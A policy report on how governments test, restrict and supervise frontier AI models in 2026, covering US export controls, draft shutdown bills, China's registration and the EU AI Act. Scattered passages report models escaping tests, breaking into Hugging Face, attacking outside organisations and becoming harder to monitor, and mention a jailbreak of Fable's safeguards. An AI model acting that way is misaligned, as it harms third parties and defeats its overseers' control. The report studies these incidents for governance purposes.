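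AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a run. It has also started to use more simulations. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a cyber exercise, using other AI models to simulate the outside world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulation put no real people at risk, but it is less realistic than the internet and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

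### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that developers cooperate more fully than they would under a law. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI unreleased models and versions without classifiers, and their engineers can explain how a model works and help when a test breaks. A company acting under legal compulsion might provide only what the law required and refer all further questions to its lawyers. Legislators would also struggle to specify the right access in advance, because testers' needs change with each generation of models.

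A tester that depends on companies' goodwill could be reluctant to embarrass them. AISI's record in 2026 is fairly reassuring, since it published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI within two months. The greater weakness of relying on goodwill is that companies can stop providing access.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before release. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time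 in a month to submit a model. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had good relations with the developers throughout, but a third party could still block its access to their models.

A British law requiring access might not have prevented this. Parliament can set conditions that developers must meet to sell a model in Britain, but it has much less power over an unreleased model on a server in California, especially if the US government tells the company to keep it there. The company could delay the British launch, and the institute would then see the model later than it does now. The EU's AI Office, which has a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, faces the same limit.

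A legal right would still be useful in the ordinary case, where a developer is short of time or fears a bad result and no foreign government is involved. It could coexist with voluntary cooperation. American carmakers start most recalls themselves, knowing that the regulator can order one if they don't. A testing institute could work the same way, with voluntary agreements for deeper access and a minimum level of access set by law for when a developer refuses to sign.

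## Permitting, delaying and withdrawing a model

If a testing institute finds that a new model could help people attack hospitals, its staff can warn the developer and brief ministers, but neither the British nor the American institute can stop the release. Another official has to do that, and needs a legal ground for it. Under a licensing rule, a developer must get government permission before releasing a model. Under a power of withdrawal, developers can release models without permission, and officials intervene only when they object to one.

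China requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, and the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market. Britain has no general power to stop a frontier model. The United States has no licensing law, but in June 2026 its government caused one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a third.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

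President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order's section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to prepare a test and a procedure.

A model becomes a covered frontier model if it scores above a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but a company can't work out from public information whether its next model will qualify. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it gave expert help with dangerous biological viruses.

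The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Under the order, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to those partners. Fortune (2026) and others mistakenly describe this as the period before a broader release. If the partners were due to get a model on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, about two months before ordinary users.

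The order then states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but both a May draft and the final text ruled that out, according to Tech Policy Press. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

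### Two companies in June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two closely related models of which Fable is the public version. The requirement, set out in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

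The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the concern to an American company that had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method supposedly let the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It says a demonstration turned up a few minor, known flaws that rival models could also find.

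Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, but this cooperation gave it little protection.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These were mostly American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable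 had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). He did not explain whether he meant alignment in the sense AI researchers use.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Officials had approved each partner by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. In early July, the Commerce Department approved a wide release.

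| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The president orders a voluntary review framework | Executive order, which disclaims licensing |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the export regulations |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the rule on Mythos 5 | The same export powers |
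| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners | None; officials made a request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | The same export powers |
| 8 July | Axios reports that GPT-5.6 has clearance for a wide release | None; OpenAI had agreed to wait |
| 1 August | Officials finish the framework | Executive Order 14409 |

### Is access to a model an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone hands controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department usually regulates through published lists, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. Sending a letter is much faster than writing a rule, and nobody outside the department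 has to agree to it.

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either ground was enough, mainly because a user of Fable only receives answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. As Mayer Brown notes, Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it can't do so now. The rule on military intelligence is also a poor match for the letter, because it names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner everywhere, including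 citizens of close allies.

Commerce could reply that access is as good as possession because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. The regulations do not count potential access as a release of technology. They also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original instructions from it.

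Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little time to settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the letter, the president had put the NSA's director in charge of judging which models have dangerous cyber skills, yet Commerce could shut down a model without a formal review by the NSA or anyone else.

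### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September a coalition from left and right was calling for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) reported that the big companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. A small developer that can't read the rules may not learn until launch that it needed to contact the NSA months earlier.

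The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) found them only "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The office of the National Cyber Director later refused to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

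Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and hackers could learn which skills the government fears most. But officials could explain who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object without revealing any test questions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which nearly lost its early access to American models in September.

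### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, makes the fullest argument for the claim in its title. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one.

The argument starts from the government's ability to stop a model. The events of 12 June showed that it could do this in practice, whether or not it had the legal power, because Anthropic complied at once. But this is a single case, and it concerned a model already on sale. A power to withdraw products does not by itself make a licensing system. For example, the US car regulator can order a recall, but carmakers don't need permission to sell a new car.

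Conner also argues that other developers now act under the threat of the same treatment. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change to a limited release as "bad news". According to Fortune, the company described its cooperation as voluntary and called the limited release the best route to wider availability. OpenAI could have cooperated voluntarily and still been responding to a threat, since a company may volunteer because it expects the alternative to be worse. Conner has no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic switched off its best models.

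The last step is the strongest because OpenAI waited for an official decision before it released GPT-5.6 widely, and waiting for permission is the essence of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited release. The Brennan Center (2026) had already suggested that the "chaotic" ban on Fable might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

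The arguments that the system remains voluntary are mainly legal. The order sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the framework. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. OpenAI also presented its delay as temporary and wrote that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

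The legal point is sound but protects a developer less than it seems to. A court can help only if somebody sues, and a company might reasonably prefer losing two weeks of sales to fighting a government that is also its customer. It would be a better test if a developer turned down a request and released its model anyway, but neither company tried this in June. So for a few weeks the two companies needed permission in practice, with no published criteria, deadline or appeal. It is hard to tell how far this is still true while the framework is secret.

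Critics on both sides worry about favouritism. Conner points out that officials could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a government with coercive powers would hold models "hostage for political concessions", for example by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. It prefers the voluntary tests that Commerce's centre already runs.

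### Why a government might need the power

On the day it lost its two models, Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the method and wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would also accept a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

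One reason for such a power is that the developer earns the money from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Even a conscientious company is under pressure to keep up with rivals. Officials may also hold secret intelligence that they can't share with the company's whole safety team, such as evidence that a hostile state is already using a jailbreak. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can retrieve the copies, so a power to withdraw open-weight models would be nearly useless unless officials could also block their release.

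Supporters of a shutdown power also think it would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office. The comparison is only partly fair, because drivers control their own brakes, while the government would control the shutdown power.

A wrong decision can do serious harm. Defenders used Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did, and Axios reported that its removal had weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. Delaying a model also does little good if officials lack the staff to examine it in the meantime. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had hired no experts for this work and now had an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS.

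### Three drafts of a power to stop

Members of Congress and Anthropic have each drafted bills that would create a legal basis for stopping a model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in September. Representatives Lieu and Moran wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The table's description of Anthropic's draft is based on The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

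| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA | A court, at the government's request |
| On what ground | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| When a judge gets involved | After a final order, up to 45 days from the first one | After the order, if the company petitions within 60 days | Before any block |

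The FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists three kinds of incident that count: a model helps someone make or use a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

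The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It would lapse after 45 days at most. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Each day of disobedience could cost $10 million, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

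This would be a clear improvement for a company like Anthropic, which in June got a letter without specifics. But under the text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), no court could review a provisional order before the final one, unless the company claimed a constitutional violation. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a repeat could begin and end before a judge could consider whether the Secretary had the facts right.

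The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors evidently wanted to prevent another improvised shutdown. But Lutnick's letter relied partly on the danger that foreign intelligence services would get the models. A future secretary could argue that this danger is a separate ground for restricting a model and use the export rules again. Legislators who want to prevent this should probably mention export controls by name.

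The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) would let the government act only after an incident, such as unintended conduct by a model that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, or a model's sabotage of its own shutdown, so the government could not have used it to delay GPT-5.6. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which would seem to rule out the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people from inside a British test. Once an order was in force, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

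Anthropic's draft is the most protective of developers, since the government would have to persuade a court first. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress, but its approach has a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court ruled that state film censors had to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech but would build such constitutional protections into any licensing of them. Unlike a film under review, a model that is helping people break into banks keeps doing damage while a court deliberates. However, courts can issue emergency orders within hours if officials have evidence ready.

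None of the three could withdraw a model whose weights are already public. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its orders would also cover modified versions and bind anyone who knowingly works with the developer. The orders would not reach someone abroad who had downloaded the weights and had no ties to the developer.

### Registration in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the market by declining to register it. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and register any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes practically any general chatbot. The rules exempt a model that a laboratory uses only internally, however capable it is.

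The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The reviewers then test the chatbot's answers and refusals.

The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there read the file, try out the service and can ask for changes. When they are satisfied, they forward the application to the national office in Beijing, which makes the final decision and issues a registration number. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model can use a shorter local procedure.

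The Cyberspace Administration said it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It registered roughly 15 to 20 a month over that period, so the procedure does not stop Chinese companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. The totals do not include companies that failed or gave up, so it is hard to judge how strict the officials are.

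In Chinese law this is a filing, which is formally lighter than a licence. In practice a company doesn't launch a public chatbot without the filing number, so here too the official name understates the government's power. Chinese developers can read the pass marks before they apply, which is an advantage American developers don't have. But the marks mostly concern content, so officials could register a chatbot without learning much about how well it writes attack software.

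### China's draft export controls

China is also preparing to control exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

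The Chinese draft takes the opposite position from Lutnick's letter on remote access. In June Anthropic needed a licence to answer a question from a user in Canada. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could answer questions from anywhere through a website, an app or a programming interface, but it would need permission to install a restricted model on a server abroad. This rule would be easier to enforce, because the developer would have to track a few installations rather than the nationality of millions of users. It would protect the weights from foreigners, but it would not stop a foreigner from using the Chinese website to plan an attack.

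The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the ministry could gain a chance to object before a developer publishes the weights of a restricted model. After publication, no government can stop the model. The effect on safety would depend on what officials check, and the Cyberspace Administration's tests of public chatbots were not designed for this kind of review.

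## Supervising developers and enforcing the law

A supervisor keeps watching a developer after officials have approved the release of one version of a model, and can demand changes at any time. Supervision requires a statute that sets out developers' duties, an office with the right to check compliance, and a penalty large enough to deter violations. The United States has no federal law of this kind for frontier models. The European Union has had one since 2024, and South Korea, California and New York have passed narrower ones.

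### Which models the EU law covers

The AI Act has light rules for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number inside the model) per token (a word fragment it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and is subject to the heavier rules.

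A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that is unusually capable. This flexibility matters because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some that have become ordinary.

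### The duties and the code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to test it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*.

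Article 55 is short and lacks the detail an engineer would need to apply it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework, in which it sets levels of risk and says what it will do if a model reaches them. For each new model it then examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, normally with help from outside evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on this work by the time it releases the model, but can release the model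 without waiting for a reply.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

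A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and show in its own way that it does. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. Meta therefore saved little work by not signing, though it avoided promising specific measures that the Commission could later hold it to.

### Five powers, from a letter to a fine

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. It can now compel them to, though it still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough.

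| Power | Article | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information and documents | 91 | Several rounds since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | None |
| Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk | 93 | None |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 93 | None, though a spokesperson has publicly mentioned it |
| Fine | 101 | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if it can't tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what access the developer must give. The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for any access the developer's employees have. It can also tell the developer to switch off logging,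 so that the developer can't see the testers' questions. The British and American institutes have to negotiate these terms with developers.

The Commission may hire independent experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. This precaution is sensible but awkward, because the people who know how to test frontier models have mostly learned by working for the companies that build them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for example, sits on the scientific panel, and Apollo has tested models for several of these companies.

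If an evaluation or a document reveals a problem, the Commission can request measures under Article 93 and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The developer can also offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter without finding that anyone broke the law, as it often does in competition cases. This can produce a remedy quickly, but no court then rules on what the law requires.

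Under the implementing act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must first have made a preliminary finding of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm. This power is the closest thing in EU law to the provisional order in the American FRONTIER Act, and it can be used before a model launches in Europe. Because the Commission would still need evidence of an infringement, it might be unable to act against a dangerous model that complied with every rule.

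Fines take the longest to impose. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the evidence, though only outside lawyers and experts can see some of it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the same maximum applies to refusing information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these refusals, but that figure comes from Article 99, which deals with false information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

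### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that week that the Commission had asked developers how they stop humans or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and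 said some developers got no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that does not answer gets a second request and risks a fine only after that.

Incidents that summer soon gave the Office a more urgent concern. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

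Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests became public on 9 October. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

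On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is uncertain whether the Commission would win such a case. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a test of whether the law covers such escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because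 it requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models escaped. A developer can hardly call a model unreleased if Europeans were already paying for it during the test. But if the exemption covers every test of a model that is not yet on sale, the EU's supervisor has no authority over the model when its developer knows least about it and its safeguards are often off.

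The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives an idea of the likely pace of enforcement. It opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It had many more experienced staff for that work than the AI Office has now.

### The other enforcers

The AI Office does not supervise most uses of AI. If a German company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of an American model, the AI Office supervises the American developer, and a German authority will supervise the tool. If the American developer built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both, because the 2026 amendments put it in charge of systems made by the same company as the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor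 checks AI that the EU's own institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Two other bodies advise. Representatives of the member states sit on the AI Board, where they compare experience and try to get national authorities to apply the Act in the same way. The Board can't investigate or fine anyone. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and its warnings can lead to an evaluation. National authorities can also ask the panel for help. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

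Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority investigates AI products and can order them off the market. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that certify some of those products. The table shows the position on 17 June 2026, according to a list by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

| Progress by June 2026 | Member states |
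|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or an announcement or draft law | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Some states in the middle row are further ahead than this suggests. Spain has its AI supervisor and lacks only a law designating its notifying authority. Poland's lower house had already passed its bill.

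The states have also organised the work very differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner, while Ireland spread it over 15 existing bodies and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. A company that sells the same medical software in both countries may deal with a specialist regulator in Ireland and a telecoms official in Cyprus.

The gaps already matter because the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation apply now. In a state with no authority, a victim of a local company's illegal system has nobody in that state to complain to under the Act. The Commission can take a late state to court through an infringement procedure, as it warned before the deadline, but that usually takes years.

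### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved three dates.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

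The accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 belong to the first two rows, so no inspector can enforce them before December 2027. Legislators did not change the rules for general-purpose models. They also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission had already opened an investigation in January into such images from X's chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

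Under the amendments, a small firm that sells hiring software has until the end of 2027 to comply, while the law is already fully enforceable against the developers of the most capable models. This order is defensible on safety grounds, since those models pose the larger and less reversible dangers.

### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law, like the EU's. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. Only a small part of it covers the most powerful models. The two American laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, deal only with frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with legislators that brought it close to California's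 law.

| | South Korea, AI Basic Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models or companies covered | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further tests | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
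| Main safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, run a system for handling incidents, send the results to the ministry | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| Enforcer | Ministry of Science and ICT | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
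| Maximum penalty | 30 million won | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three thresholds are ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore counts as posing systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea.

The laws also differ in how they are enforced. If a Korean company neglects its safety duties, the ministry first orders it to fix the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines, so the penalties are still largely theoretical. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea, who can receive these orders.

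California lets each developer write its own safety framework and makes it illegal for the developer to break it. This avoids the long wait for technical standards and lets the rules change as fast as the technology. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. A developer that writes ambiguous promises can usually make the same defence, and only the attorney general can take the developer to court.

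Neither state gives its officials the right to examine a model, and neither can order a model off the market under these laws. Officials can punish a developer for hiding a danger or ignoring its own rules, but they can do little about a developer that openly discloses a serious risk and releases the model anyway.

### The attempt to override state laws

Under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. AI companies and the Trump administration have pressed for pre-emption of state AI laws since 2025. They argue that a model is the same product in every state and that a developer can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules.

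The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would replace many of the states' rules.

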